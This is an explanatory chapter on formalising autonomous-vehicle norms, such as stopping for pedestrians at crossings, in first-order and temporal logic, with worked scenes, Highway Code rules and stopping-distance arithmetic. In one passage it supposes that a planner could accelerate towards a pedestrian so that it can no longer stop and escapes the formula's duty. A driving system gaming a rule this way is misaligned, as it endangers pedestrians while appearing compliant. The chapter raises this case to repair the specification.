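# Writing ethical norms for autonomous vehicles in first-order logic

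## What a norm and a first-order formula are

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software. Its perception system identifies what is around the vehicle, its prediction system estimates where those things will go, and its planner decides what to do next. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) divides planning into two layers. A behaviour planner picks a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change, and a motion planner computes the exact path and speed. Decisions at both layers affect other people. The manoeuvre may cut off a cyclist, and the path may pass half a metre or two metres from a child.

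A norm is a statement of what a road user ought to, may or must not do, for example "give way to people on foot". Human drivers fill in the details from experience, but someone has to spell them out for software. One way to do this is to write the norm as a formula of first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects, their attributes and their relations. Any stretch of driving then either satisfies the formula or violates it. A formula used this way is called a property, and the vehicle whose behaviour we check against it is called the ego vehicle.

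Norms for driving include traffic laws, ethical norms and safety requirements. A traffic law binds because a legislature enacted it, and police and courts enforce it. An ethical norm rests on reasons, such as how easily a car kills a pedestrian, and it holds whether or not a statute repeats it. A safety requirement is an engineering target, such as always staying at least two seconds away from hitting the vehicle in front. The three overlap heavily, and running somebody over violates all of them, but a driver who crosses a solid line to get around a stalled car may break the letter of the law without wronging anybody. Manas and colleagues report one proposal for such cases, the "rulebook" of Censi and colleagues, which ranks ethical considerations like not harming pedestrians above traffic law, and traffic law above customs like taking turns where two lanes merge. You can't tell from the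 symbols of a first-order formula which kind of norm it came from, or even that it is a norm. Operators for obligation belong to deontic logic, which is introduced with the safe-distance case.

### One road scene in symbols

In this example, a street has two cars and one person on it. The ego vehicle, *e*, is moving. The other car, *b*, is stationary at the kerb. The person, *p*, has just stepped into the road in front of *e*.

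To describe this scene in first-order logic, one first fixes the domain, the set of objects under discussion: here {e, b, p}. The names e, b and p are constants, and each denotes one member of the domain. Then come the predicates, symbols for properties and relations. In the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out, a one-place predicate picks out a subset of the domain and a two-place predicate picks out a set of ordered pairs:

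- Car = {e, b}
- Person = {p}
- Stopped = {b}
- InPath = {(p, e)}, where InPath(x, y) means that x is in the path of y

The order inside a pair matters, since InPath(p, e) is true but InPath(e, p) is false. The chapter on real collisions covers grounding, the question of what makes it true in the world that p is a person when the car has only a camera image.

Connectives build larger formulas out of smaller ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Two quantifiers supply generality, ∀x for "for all x" and ∃x for "there exists an x". With these, "the ego vehicle stops for any person in its path" becomes

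∀x ((Person(x) ∧ InPath(x, e)) → Stopped(e))

The formula is true in the scene if the conditional holds for every member of the domain in place of x. When x is e or b, the part before the arrow is false because neither is a person, so the conditional counts as true. When x is p, the part before the arrow is true but Stopped(e) is false, so the conditional is false. A "for all" formula is false if it fails for even one member of the domain, so the scene violates the property. If e stops, it joins the set Stopped and the formula becomes true.

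The step that puzzles most newcomers is the one for e and b, where a conditional counts as true because its first half is false. The full table for the arrow is short:

| A: a person is in e's path | B: e stands still | A → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The last two rows make sense if one thinks of a promise. Someone who promises to stop for anyone in the road does not break that promise by driving down an empty street. They break it only by failing to stop when someone is there, which is the second row.

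Those two rows are a problem for anyone testing a vehicle, though, because a thousand simulated drives on empty streets would all satisfy the pedestrian property without showing how the vehicle behaves around pedestrians. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) built a test generator, *STADA*, to address this. They treat a driving rule as a precondition (the part before the arrow) and a postcondition (the part after it), and they point out that randomly generated tests may never make the precondition true. Their tool starts from the formula and constructs simulated scenes that lead towards the precondition. It matched the coverage of the best of three rival methods with about a sixth of the simulations.

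A related mistake is to pair a quantifier with the wrong connective. "There is a person for whom e stops" is written with "and", as ∃x (Person(x) ∧ StopsFor(e, x)). If an arrow replaces the ∧, the formula is true whenever the domain contains anything that is not a person, such as the parked car b.

The order of the quantifiers matters too. Let a second person, *q*, step out, and suppose that b gives way only to p and e gives way only to q. Then it is true that every person has some car that gives way to them:

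∀x (Person(x) → ∃y (Car(y) ∧ GivesWay(y, x)))

It is false that there is some one car that gives way to every person:

∃y (Car(y) ∧ ∀x (Person(x) → GivesWay(y, x)))

The English sentence "a car gives way to every person" is ambiguous in the strict sense because it has two distinct readings, each with its own formula. Somebody drafting a norm probably wants a third formula, with two "for all"s, that gives *every* car a duty towards *every* person. If p is the only person on the road, the two original formulas always agree, so a test with a single pedestrian cannot distinguish them. A word like "safe" is vague rather than ambiguous. It has no sharp boundary, and no arrangement of quantifiers will supply one, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

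Philosophers of logic disagree about how faithful such a formula is to the sentence it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several views, including that formulas should replace natural language, which is too ambiguous and vague for serious work, and that a formula is a mathematical model of the sentence, as point masses are a model of physical bodies. The second view is the safer working assumption for driving norms, because a model can be useful and still leave out something that mattered.

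### Why a duty to everyone needs variables

Propositional logic is the simpler system that keeps the connectives and drops everything else. It has no objects, no variables and no quantifiers, and its smallest units are whole sentences. Let P₁ stand for "pedestrian 1 is in the path" and S for "the ego vehicle stands still". The duty to pedestrian 1 is then P₁ → S, and for three pedestrians one writes

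(P₁ → S) ∧ (P₂ → S) ∧ (P₃ → S)

Whoever writes this formula has to know the number of pedestrians in advance. A fourth pedestrian has no letter, so the formula is true however the car treats her. The first-order version works for any number of pedestrians, because ∀x covers every one in the domain. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds its driving vocabulary for such formulas from one-place predicates such as IsPedestrian and two-place predicates such as LeftOf. Its pedestrian rule is the first case below.

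A common way to avoid quantifiers in the formula is to define a single proposition, "somebody is in the path", and let the perception system determine at each moment whether it is true. The quantifier is then part of the proposition's definition. This works for "stop if anybody is in the way", but not for norms that have to follow the same individual through time.

### Time, traces and "always"

The formulas so far describe a single moment. To describe a drive, we add a time argument to each predicate. For example, Stopped(e, t) means that e is stationary at time t. The domain now contains moments as well as road users, and quantifiers can range over either.

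A trace is a time-ordered record of the states and events of one drive or simulation. *Natural Adversaries* (2024), a paper on fooling driving software with objects at the roadside, treats a trace as a sequence of scenes π₀, π₁, …, πₙ, each of which fixes what is true at that step. One of its examples is a speed that always stays below 100. In first-order terms this is

∀t (speed(t) < 100)

with t running over the steps from 0 to n. A trace with speeds 60, 95, 101 and 90 violates it at step 2, and the return to 90 afterwards does not repair the violation.

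Temporal logic expresses the same conditions without the time variable. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives a rule for translating each of them into a first-order formula. From the start of a trace, "always p" abbreviates ∀t p(t) and "eventually p" abbreviates ∃t p(t). "p until q" means that q holds at some time s and p holds at every time before s. Whether "always" includes the present moment can change whether a car satisfies a norm. In Arthur Prior's original tense logic, it covers only later moments, while in linear temporal logic, the version most computer scientists use, it also includes the present. A car that is speeding now but keeps to the limit from the next moment on satisfies "always keep to the limit" only on Prior's reading.

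Very little gets lost in the abbreviation as far as time itself goes. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that on continuous linear time the two operators "since" and "until" suffice to express every temporal operator that first-order logic can define. His theorem is about moments, however, and not about cyclists. Saha and colleagues give a property for overtaking a bicycle, in which each basic proposition describes a whole scene:

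(behind_bike ∧ bike_safe_distance ∧ eventually in_front_bike) → next (bike_safe_distance until in_front_bike)

They define behind_bike to be true when the set of things ahead of the ego vehicle contains at least one bike. Suppose in_front_bike has the matching definition, and suppose the road holds two bikes, one ahead of the ego vehicle and one trailing behind it. Then in_front_bike is true from the start, because of the trailing bike. The "until" is fulfilled at the very next step, and the car can squeeze past the leading bike at any distance it likes without violating the property. A variable for the bike closes the gap:

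∀x ((Bike(x) ∧ Behind(e, x, 0) ∧ Safe(e, x, 0) ∧ ∃s InFront(e, x, s)) → ∃s (s ≥ 1 ∧ InFront(e, x, s) ∧ ∀u (1 ≤ u < s → Safe(e, x, u))))

This is uglier, but it is about the same bike throughout.

### Proving, monitoring and choosing

Once somebody has written the formula, there are three quite different things to do with it.

An engineer can try to prove that a design satisfies a norm written as a formula. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. In deductive verification, one describes the system in logic and derives the formula from that description. In model checking, a program checks the formula against every possible execution of a model of the system. Both methods cover drives that nobody has made yet, but the result applies only to the description or model, which a real car with worn brakes may not match.

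Monitoring is more modest, since a program evaluates the formula on only one trace, during or after the drive, and reports any violation. Manas and colleagues mention a monitor by Yu and colleagues that continuously checks speed and the distance to other vehicles and can trigger emergency braking. A report of no violations is evidence about that drive, but logic alone does not let us infer anything about the next one.

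The planner can also use the formula to choose between actions, by forecasting a trace for each one and rejecting any whose trace violates the property. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with the two-second rule. The ego vehicle is 6.5 metres from the end of its lane, travelling at 5 metres per second, and has to continue into the left or the right lane. Each lane has a car 2 metres in. The left car is also travelling at 5 metres per second, and the right car at 2. The left lane passes because the gap never closes. The right lane fails because, with cars 3 metres long, the bumpers are 5.5 metres apart and the gap closes at 3 metres per second, so the cars would collide after about 1.8 seconds.

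One such check took well under a millisecond, which is fast enough for a moving car. The weak point is the forecast, in which Labzhaniia and colleagues assume that every other vehicle keeps its acceleration constant. They accept that the verdicts hold only under that assumption. If the car on the left brakes hard, the approved choice turns out to be wrong.

### Moral rules as formulas to prove

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, made an early proposal for ethics along the lines of proof. Building on Abramson and Pike, they represent a moral rule by a first-order formula F and call an agent's behaviour ethical if it entails F, that is, if F holds in everything the agent's specification allows it to do. Their road examples all have the form "context → constraint":

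- lane = highway → speed ≤ 130
- weather = ice → speed ≤ 30
- lane = highway → speed ≥ 80

Mermet and Simon class the 130 km/h limit as a safety property, which the car must satisfy to work correctly. The limit on ice is a moral rule of caution. A car that breaks it may still be valid, but it is not fit for a system in which the preservation of life counts. The minimum of 80 km/h is a moral rule of respect for other drivers. On an icy highway, no speed satisfies both this minimum and the rule of caution. They reserve the term "ethical rule" for a ranking that resolves such conflicts.

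Mermet and Simon prefer theorem proving to model checking because the number of possible executions explodes when several agents act at once. Tools that go through the executions often deal with this by reducing the property to propositional formulas, which loses the predicates. A theorem prover works on the formula itself and never lists the executions. However, first-order logic is only semi-decidable. If F follows from the specification, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if F does not follow, the search may run forever. Until the prover finds a proof, the user can't tell whether the car breaks the rule or the proof is just hard to find. Mermet and Simon try to make this rarer by splitting an agent's behaviour into a tree of goals and generating many small statements, each of which an automatic prover can attempt separately.

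The argument for keeping predicates is stronger than the examples, since none of the three road formulas has a quantifier over road users. The formulas concern one car's lane, weather and speed, and a model checker could handle them if speed had a finite range of values. Mermet and Simon work through a traffic light and an awkward exchange about a meeting date in detail, but they did not test the proposal on a vehicle. Model checking has also done better in machine ethics than their objection suggests. Dennis and Fisher used it on a robot that ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, and with two or three tasks to compare, the checker could cover every combination of rankings. Combinatorial explosion is no great worry when the options are few and known, but the case for predicates is much stronger when the number of pedestrians is not fixed in advance.

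In the robot example, Dennis and Fisher verified a different kind of property, namely that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law (protect yourself), every alternative broke the first or the second. This is a property of the ethical reasoning module, the part of the software that evaluates right and wrong, and it would hold even if Asimov's laws were terrible. They approach the separate question of whether the rules are right by specifying what the system should do in particular scenarios.

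Dennis and Fisher give an example of how far the two can diverge. A smart home reasons by the principle of double effect, which requires, among other things, that a bad consequence never be the means to a good one. The house catches fire in the dark. Its designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. People need the lights on to see their way out, so a slightly bad consequence is the means to a very good one, and the reasoner rules out the evacuation. The reasoner applied the principle as written, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people asked to approve the model would have missed the problem too.

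The property "if there is a fire, the house attempts an evacuation" describes behaviour, so checking it catches this failure without inspecting the reasoner. The pedestrian formula works the same way for a car. Whether or not the car has an ethical module, we can tell from its trace whether it stopped.

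## Stopping for a pedestrian in an intersection

A vehicle must stop while a pedestrian is in the intersection. In *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving*, Saz, Xu and Fekri write this rule as

∀x₁ (IsVehicle(x₁) ∧ ∃x₂ [IsPedestrian(x₂) ∧ InIntersection(x₁, x₂)] → Stop(x₁))

IsVehicle(x₁) narrows the claim to vehicles, and the part in square brackets requires at least one pedestrian who stands in the relation InIntersection to the vehicle. By the usual convention ∧ binds more tightly than →, so everything to the left of the arrow is the condition, and Stop(x₁) is what has to follow. Since x₂ doesn't occur after the arrow, its quantifier can also move to the front, where it becomes a "for all":

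∀x₁ ∀x₂ ((IsVehicle(x₁) ∧ IsPedestrian(x₂) ∧ InIntersection(x₁, x₂)) → Stop(x₁))

"If anybody is in the intersection, stop" and "whoever is in the intersection, stop for them" come to the same thing.

In their explanation of the formula, Saz and colleagues add that the intersection has to be "relevant to" the vehicle's path. The formula has no symbol for the path or the intersection, and InIntersection takes a vehicle and a pedestrian as its arguments. The relevance therefore has to be part of the meaning of InIntersection, which a reader can't see from the formula.

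Suppose the ego vehicle *e* is about to turn left, and a pedestrian *p* is crossing at the next intersection straight ahead, which *e* will not reach. If InIntersection(e, p) only means that *p* is in some intersection, *e* has to stop, and cars in a city could hardly ever move because someone is almost always crossing somewhere. If it means that *e* and *p* are in the same intersection, *e* may drive at full speed up to an intersection where someone is crossing, because its duty to stop begins only once it is inside. The formula allows both readings, although the prose explanation rules them out.

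One can make the relevance explicit by naming the intersection. The part in brackets would then refer to an intersection c, where c is on the path of x₁ and x₂ is in c. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) does something similar for an older British rule about watching out for pedestrians at junctions. A separate "crossing-ahead check" determines whether anybody is in the way, and a controller handles giving way.

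Time is harder to add because the language that Saz and colleagues define has only one-place and two-place predicates. On(x, c, t), for "x is on crossing c at time t", has three places, so it is not part of the language. This limit is acceptable in a system that writes a new description of the scene for each decision, but not for judging a whole drive.

### What the formula is for

Saz and colleagues use the formula to decide which facts are worth sending by radio, not to judge driving. Several connected cars approach a junction, and each sees only part of it, perhaps because a truck hides a pedestrian. Each car turns what it sees into small facts such as IsPedestrian(p₁), but it may send only a limited number of them, 25 in most trials, to a roadside computer. That computer pools the facts, derives what follows from them and the traffic rules, and sends each car the conclusions that concern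 it. A language model in the car then chooses an action.

Saz and colleagues extracted the set's 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook. To choose which facts a car sends, their method assigns each rule a probability c given the facts the car would send, then measures uncertainty by summing c(1 − c) over all the rules. Each term is 0.25 when c is 0.5 and zero when c is 0 or 1. The cars send the facts that reduce this total most, which favours facts that determine whether a rule applies.

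They tested this on ten scenarios from *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 225 simulated scenes for cooperating cars. With the facts chosen this way, there were no collisions and the average driving score was 93.8 out of 100. With facts picked at random, there were 22 collisions and the average score was 46.0. (The introduction to the paper gives 16 collisions, but the results for the ten scenarios add up to 22.) The driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

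Saz and colleagues traced all of those collisions to a missing fact or warning. On a motorway slip road, for example, one of two cars on a collision course received a warning, but the other did not receive one until less than half a second remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a rule is useless when the car never receives the facts in its condition, although random choice is a weak baseline. It does not test the pedestrian formula, because both arms used the same 152 rules and there is no separate result for this one. The benchmark has a pedestrian crosswalk category, according to its documentation, ucla-mobility's *MDrive*, but none of the ten scenarios comes from it.

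The meaning of Stop also depends on how the formula is used. The roadside computer can derive Stop(v₁) while v₁ is still travelling at 50 km/h, so in that system Stop(v₁) has to be an instruction. When the formula is used as a property to check against a trace, Stop(v₁) means that the car did stop, and this is the meaning used from here on.

### Who counts as a pedestrian, and who has to stop

A woman in a wheelchair is crossing a side road as *e* turns into it. If a pedestrian is a person on foot, *e* has no duty to her under the formula. Rule H2 in the *Introduction* to the UK Highway Code, the official guide to using the roads in England, Scotland and Wales, counts users of wheelchairs and mobility scooters as pedestrians. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), a paper on formal specifications of driving, quotes the German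 traffic code's rule on crossings, which also names wheelchair users alongside people on foot.

The word in H2 is "include", which gives a drafter two conditionals but no definition:

∀x (WheelchairUser(x) → Pedestrian(x))

∀x (MobilityScooterUser(x) → Pedestrian(x))

These put people into the set but keep nobody out. If the woman were instead a man pushing a bicycle, he would be a pedestrian in the ordinary sense, because he is walking, but a drafter who classifies people by what they have with them would call him a cyclist. The duty in H2 towards people crossing a side road covers only pedestrians, and H2 does not mention people pushing bicycles. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes similar cases in its test scenes, such as children who keep crossing the road on scooters and a rider who drags a dead e-scooter into the lane. The chapter on real collisions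 covers whether software recognises such people. Even if it recognises them perfectly, somebody has to decide whether they are in the set.

For an ethical norm, a broad definition of "pedestrian" that includes a person walking a bicycle seems right. The duty to stop exists because cars easily kill people outside them, and walking beside a bicycle gives a person no protection. If the definition is too broad, the car sometimes waits a few seconds for somebody who had no legal priority.

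H2 applies to drivers, motorcyclists, cyclists, horse riders and horse-drawn vehicles, while the formula applies to anything that satisfies IsVehicle, which presumably excludes a horse. This difference doesn't matter for a property about one car, where the constant *e* replaces the variable x₁. Whether the car is turning does matter, because under H2 drivers should give way to people who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. If *e* is going straight along the main road and a man at the kerb is waiting to cross in front of it, *e* has no duty to him under H2. Rule 8, in the Code's *Rules pedestrians 1 to 35*, is addressed to pedestrians and states that other traffic should give way when they are crossing or waiting to cross at a junction. Its first sentence isn't limited to turning traffic, so read alone it would apply to *e*.

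"Junction" is also ambiguous. When the British driving agency DVSA explained the new rule in *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a reader asked whether cars leaving a busy roundabout would now have to stop on it for somebody waiting at the exit. Nobody can evaluate a formula with the predicate Junction(c) without first answering that question.

### The person at the kerb

H2 covers people "crossing or waiting to cross", but the formula covers only people in the intersection. If *e* turns in front of a man waiting at the kerb to cross, it satisfies the formula but does not do what H2 recommends.

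The Code's rule on waiting pedestrians has changed. In an older text of *The Official Highway Code*, drivers approaching a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without lights, only have to look out for people waiting and be ready to slow down or stop. The current text, in *Pedestrian crossings rules 191 to 199*, adds that drivers should give way to them. It still uses "MUST", which marks a legal requirement, only for people who have moved onto the crossing. The chapter on the Highway Code discusses this distinction.

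Extending the formula to pedestrians who are waiting to cross only requires replacing On(x, c, t) with On(x, c, t) ∨ WaitingToCross(x, c, t). Grounding the new predicate is harder, because waiting to cross is an intention and a sensor only measures positions and speeds. *Risk Management Core* (2023) assumes that any pedestrian near the crosswalk intends to use it. *Ein Beitrag* makes the same assumption about anybody in the area where people step onto the crossing, and adds that court rulings might refute it. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) uses movement instead, so that a person begins to enter the crosswalk at the instant she starts moving towards it, even if she is still on the pavement.

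These groundings disagree about quite ordinary people:

| Person | Waiting or crossing (H2) | Near the crossing | Moving towards the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman stands at the kerb, waiting for a gap in the traffic | counts | counts | doesn't count |
| A man stands at the same spot, waiting for a bus | doesn't count | counts | doesn't count |
| A boy runs towards the crossing, still ten metres away | doesn't count | doesn't count | counts |

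Kapania and colleagues made this choice because one of their design requirements is that the car should wait for a crossing to begin before it yields. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying conflict. Passengers may expect the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early out of respect for their right of way. The movement test favours passengers over pedestrians, and bold pedestrians over cautious ones. Earlier research cited by Kapania and colleagues found that human drivers yield more readily to people who walk briskly up to a crosswalk. A car that waits for movement has the same bias, so the woman who stands and waits politely may wait for a long time. The nearness test also makes mistakes, and the boy is a reason to use both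 tests, but most of its mistakes only delay the passengers for a few seconds at a bus stop.

*Risk Management Core* considers a pedestrian who crosses the road between the car and the crosswalk. Since she isn't near the crosswalk, the rule assigns her no intention to cross and the car no duty to stop for her, so a car that follows the specification exactly can injure her. Salem and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a child who believes it has right of way steps out beyond the markings. In first-order terms, the mistake is in the domain. If the variable c ranges only over marked crossings, a rule that holds "for all c" doesn't cover the place where she is walking. It is safer to define a crossing as any strip of road that somebody is using to get to the other side.

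### When the duty begins and ends

Stop(x₁) does not specify a time, and it could describe three different behaviours. If it means "is standing still", a car 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h violates the formula the moment a woman steps off the kerb, however well it drives afterwards. If it means "is braking", a car can satisfy the formula and still hit her. Most people take it to mean that the car halts before it reaches her.

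Even that may be more than the norm needs. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) uses a different duty for a crosswalk:

always (p → ¬c) ∧ eventually t

Here p means that a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, c that the car is on it, and t that the car has reached its destination. The car must keep off the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it, but it doesn't necessarily have to stop. It can slow down early and cross after the pedestrian has left. Stopping on the crosswalk in front of a pedestrian violates the property. The second half of the formula rules out a car that never leaves its garage, which would satisfy the first half.

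The simulation in that paper gave a collision with the pedestrian a penalty of 8 and let the car accept risk up to a threshold, so the rule was not absolute. At thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 5, the car stopped, each time closer to the crosswalk. At 10, it hit the pedestrian, because a threshold higher than the penalty for the collision could not rule the collision out.

American law is similarly split. According to Kapania and colleagues, nine states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk without signals, and another nineteen only require them to yield.

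States also differ on when the duty ends. Suppose the woman has passed in front of *e* and is now on the far half of the road. In California, Kapania and colleagues report, the duty covers the whole crosswalk, but in Louisiana only the vehicle's half. So *e* may set off in Louisiana while in California it still has to wait. The picture that illustrates H2 is on the Californian side, since its caption tells drivers to wait for the pedestrian to cross before turning. Kapania and colleagues handle the difference with an adjustable endpoint x_F, and define

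inCrosswalk = 1 if ẋ ≠ 0 or 0 ≤ x ≤ x_F, and 0 otherwise

where x is the pedestrian's position along the line of the crosswalk and ẋ is her speed along it. Their prose has her moving *towards* the crosswalk. The formula has her moving in either direction, so it remains true after she has crossed and is walking away on the other side, and a car that followed it literally would wait until she stood still. As with the relevant intersection, the qualification that makes the rule sensible is in the prose and missing from the symbols.

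Testing whether a car has the right endpoint requires pairs of scenes. *VLADriveBench* (2026) includes some, set on a straight simulated road with no other traffic. It varies when a pedestrian starts to cross, so that in some scenes the person is still in the car's path when it arrives and in others has just left it. The test is uninformative if the car stops in every scene or in none.

Stopping does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt, either. *CoSel* (2026), a system for cooperative driving, collided with 13 pedestrians in deliberately hard simulations. In four of these collisions, the pedestrian came into contact with the front of a car that had already braked to below 0.5 metres per second. The simulated pedestrians are scripted and do not react to the car, whereas a real person would probably have noticed it. But an evaluator who counts any speed below 0.5 metres per second as a standstill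 would find that the car stopped for all four pedestrians.

### When stopping is impossible

Let *e* travel at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres

This is close to official advice for human drivers. Oxfordshire County Council's *Cut your speed* gives a thinking distance of 9 metres and a braking distance of 14 metres at 30 mph, again 23 metres in total.

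Now a person steps out 15 metres ahead. The car covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and has 8.1 metres left to brake in, so it reaches the person's line at

√(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 8.1) ≈ 9.8 metres per second

or about 35 km/h. No choice open to the car after that first step would have brought it to a halt in time. If the norm is "halt before you reach the pedestrian", every possible behaviour violates it, including the best one.

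Judges may find that unfair, and many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The formula is also useless to a planner, because it rules out every action and gives no reason to prefer braking to accelerating.

This situation is fairly common in tests. *CoSel* reports the car's distance from the crossing point when a pedestrian starts to walk towards the car's path. The median is 20 metres on the *MDrive* benchmark and 12 metres in the hard set. A car travelling at 50 km/h could not stop in time in at least half of the cases in each.

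Whether the car can stop in time depends on the assumptions, though. Kapania and colleagues assume braking of up to 9 metres per second squared and no delay in the brakes. A car at 50 km/h would then stop in 10.7 metres, so it could have stopped for the person at 15. The road safety charity Brake reports in *Stopping distances* that the research firm TRL puts the average driver's thinking time at 1.5 seconds, more than double the 0.67 seconds behind the Highway Code's figures. With that thinking time, the stopping distance at 50 km/h is 37 metres. It is 39 metres with the half-second reaction and a wet road, where Oxfordshire County Council says braking takes twice as long. To use "could have stopped" in a rule, a drafter has to decide whose reactions and which brakes to assume.

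### A refined formula, step by step

The choices so far suggest a better property for *e*. We let the domain contain road users, crossings and moments of time, and start with the duty to keep off an occupied crossing:

∀x ∀c ∀t ((Pedestrian(x) ∧ Crossing(c) ∧ On(x, c, t)) → ¬On(e, c, t))

This improves on the first formula. The problem of the relevant intersection disappears because *e* is never on a crossing that it doesn't visit. The duty also ends automatically when x leaves c.

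It is still too strict, however. Someone may step onto the crossing when *e* is 15 metres away, or when *e* is already halfway across, and *e* then violates the property through no fault of its own. So we add a condition CanStopBefore(e, c, t), which is true when c lies ahead on the path of *e* and

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12

where d is the distance from *e* to the crossing and v its speed at time t, in metres and seconds. This needs two times, since the car's ability to stop matters at one moment and its presence on the crossing at a later one:

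∀x ∀c ∀t ∀t′ ((Pedestrian(x) ∧ Crossing(c) ∧ On(x, c, t) ∧ CanStopBefore(e, c, t) ∧ t ≤ t′) → ¬On(e, c, t′))

Unfortunately t′ ranges over all later times. Once anybody has used the crossing in front of it, *e* can never drive over that crossing again. The repair is to require that the person has been on the crossing the whole time from t to t′:

∀x ∀c ∀t ∀t′ ((Pedestrian(x) ∧ Crossing(c) ∧ CanStopBefore(e, c, t) ∧ t ≤ t′ ∧ ∀u (t ≤ u ≤ t′ → On(x, c, u))) → ¬On(e, c, t′))

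The formula means that if a pedestrian is on a crossing while *e* can still stop before reaching it, *e* stays off the crossing until the pedestrian has left. The formula no longer has a separate clause On(x, c, t) because the part about u already includes time t.

This version does not protect people waiting at the kerb. One could replace On(x, c, u) with On(x, c, u) ∨ WaitingToCross(x, c, u), but then a pedestrian who is waiting for the car to go first can hold it there indefinitely. If WaitingToCross is judged by nearness instead of intention, a person at a nearby bus stop also holds the car until the bus comes. A duty to people who are waiting therefore needs its own end condition, such as a few seconds in which nobody moves.

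To compare the first formula with the refined one, we have to define Stop(e) over a whole drive. In the table, Stop(e) is true if *e* stops short of the crossing at some point while the woman is on it. The road is dry, and the reaction time and braking are as before.

| Scene | First formula | Refined formula |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** She steps onto the crossing when *e* is 40 m away at 50 km/h. *e* halts, then drives across while she is still on it. | satisfied | violated |
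| **B.** She steps on at the same distance and speed. *e* slows to walking pace and rolls across after she has reached the pavement. | violated | satisfied |
| **C.** She steps on when *e* is 15 m away at 50 km/h. *e* brakes fully and reaches the crossing at 35 km/h, with her still on it. | violated | satisfied |
| **D.** She steps on when *e* is 30 m away at 80 km/h. *e* brakes fully and reaches the crossing at 59 km/h, with her still on it. | violated | satisfied |

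The formulas agree on simpler cases. A car that stops and waits satisfies both, and a car that keeps driving from 40 metres away while the pedestrian is crossing violates both. In scene A, the first formula gives the wrong answer because it doesn't specify how long the car must remain stopped. Reading Stop(e) as remaining stopped until the pedestrian has left would produce a violation, but the drafter would have to add that to the predicate's meaning. In scene B, the refined formula allows considerate driving that the first forbids, and in scene C, it excuses a driver who did what was possible.

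### The driver who is going too fast

At 80 km/h, *e* needs 52 metres to stop. With the pedestrian 30 metres away, CanStopBefore is false, so the condition of the refined formula fails and *e* satisfies the property even though it hits her at 59 km/h. At 50 km/h, *e* would have stopped with 7 metres to spare, so it is exempt from the duty to stop only because it was speeding.

This is worse for a planner than for a judge. A planner that searches for any behaviour compatible with the formula could detect a woman walking towards the kerb and accelerate, so that by the time she steps out it can no longer stop and has no duty to stop. Accelerating can also be legitimate. The controller that Kapania and colleagues built speeds up when the car is too close to stop, to clear the crosswalk before the pedestrian arrives. In the riskiest of their simulated crossings, the car still kept at least 2 metres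 to the side of the pedestrian, although those tests had a speed limit of 4.5 metres per second, about 16 km/h. The refined formula doesn't distinguish this manoeuvre from accelerating to avoid the duty to stop.

The norm needs a second formula for the car's approach to the intersection, which can draw on two rules in the Highway Code. Under Rule 125, in *Control of the vehicle rules 117 to 126*, drivers should reduce speed when they share the road with pedestrians, particularly children. Under Rule 126, in *The Official Highway Code*, they should drive at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

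An obvious translation is that CanStopBefore(e, c, t) must hold whenever a crossing lies ahead. But the distance d shrinks as the car approaches. Two metres before the crossing the highest permissible speed is about 10 km/h, and at the edge it is zero, so the car would have to stop at every crossing whether or not anybody was there. A fixed distance D avoids this:

∀c ∀t ((Crossing(c) ∧ Approaching(e, c, t)) → 0.5·speed(e, t) + speed(e, t)²/12 ≤ D)

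Approaching(e, c, t) could mean that the crossing is on the path of *e* and at most 60 metres ahead. With D at 25 metres, a car at 50 km/h satisfies the formula and one at 80 km/h violates it. That gives the right result for scene D and doesn't change the results for B and C.

D is the shortest distance ahead of the car at which someone can step out and the car can still stop for them. The logic does not determine its value. If D is 15 metres, the car's top speed near a crossing is about 39 km/h, which prevents the seemingly unavoidable collision in scene C. If D is 12 metres, the top speed is about 34 km/h. Each reduction in D delays every passenger slightly at every crossing and protects a few more people who step out late. Rule 125 suggests that D should be smaller where there are children, and expressing this would require another predicate.

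If CanStopBefore were calculated from the speed limit instead of the car's actual speed, the duty would apply in scene D without the second formula, because a car at the 50 km/h limit could have stopped. But a cautious driver doing 30 km/h on the same street, who can stop in 10 metres, would have no duty to someone who steps out 15 metres ahead. Adding an "or", so that the duty holds if the car could stop from either speed, fixes this but still treats the speed limit as safe, which it may not be outside a school.

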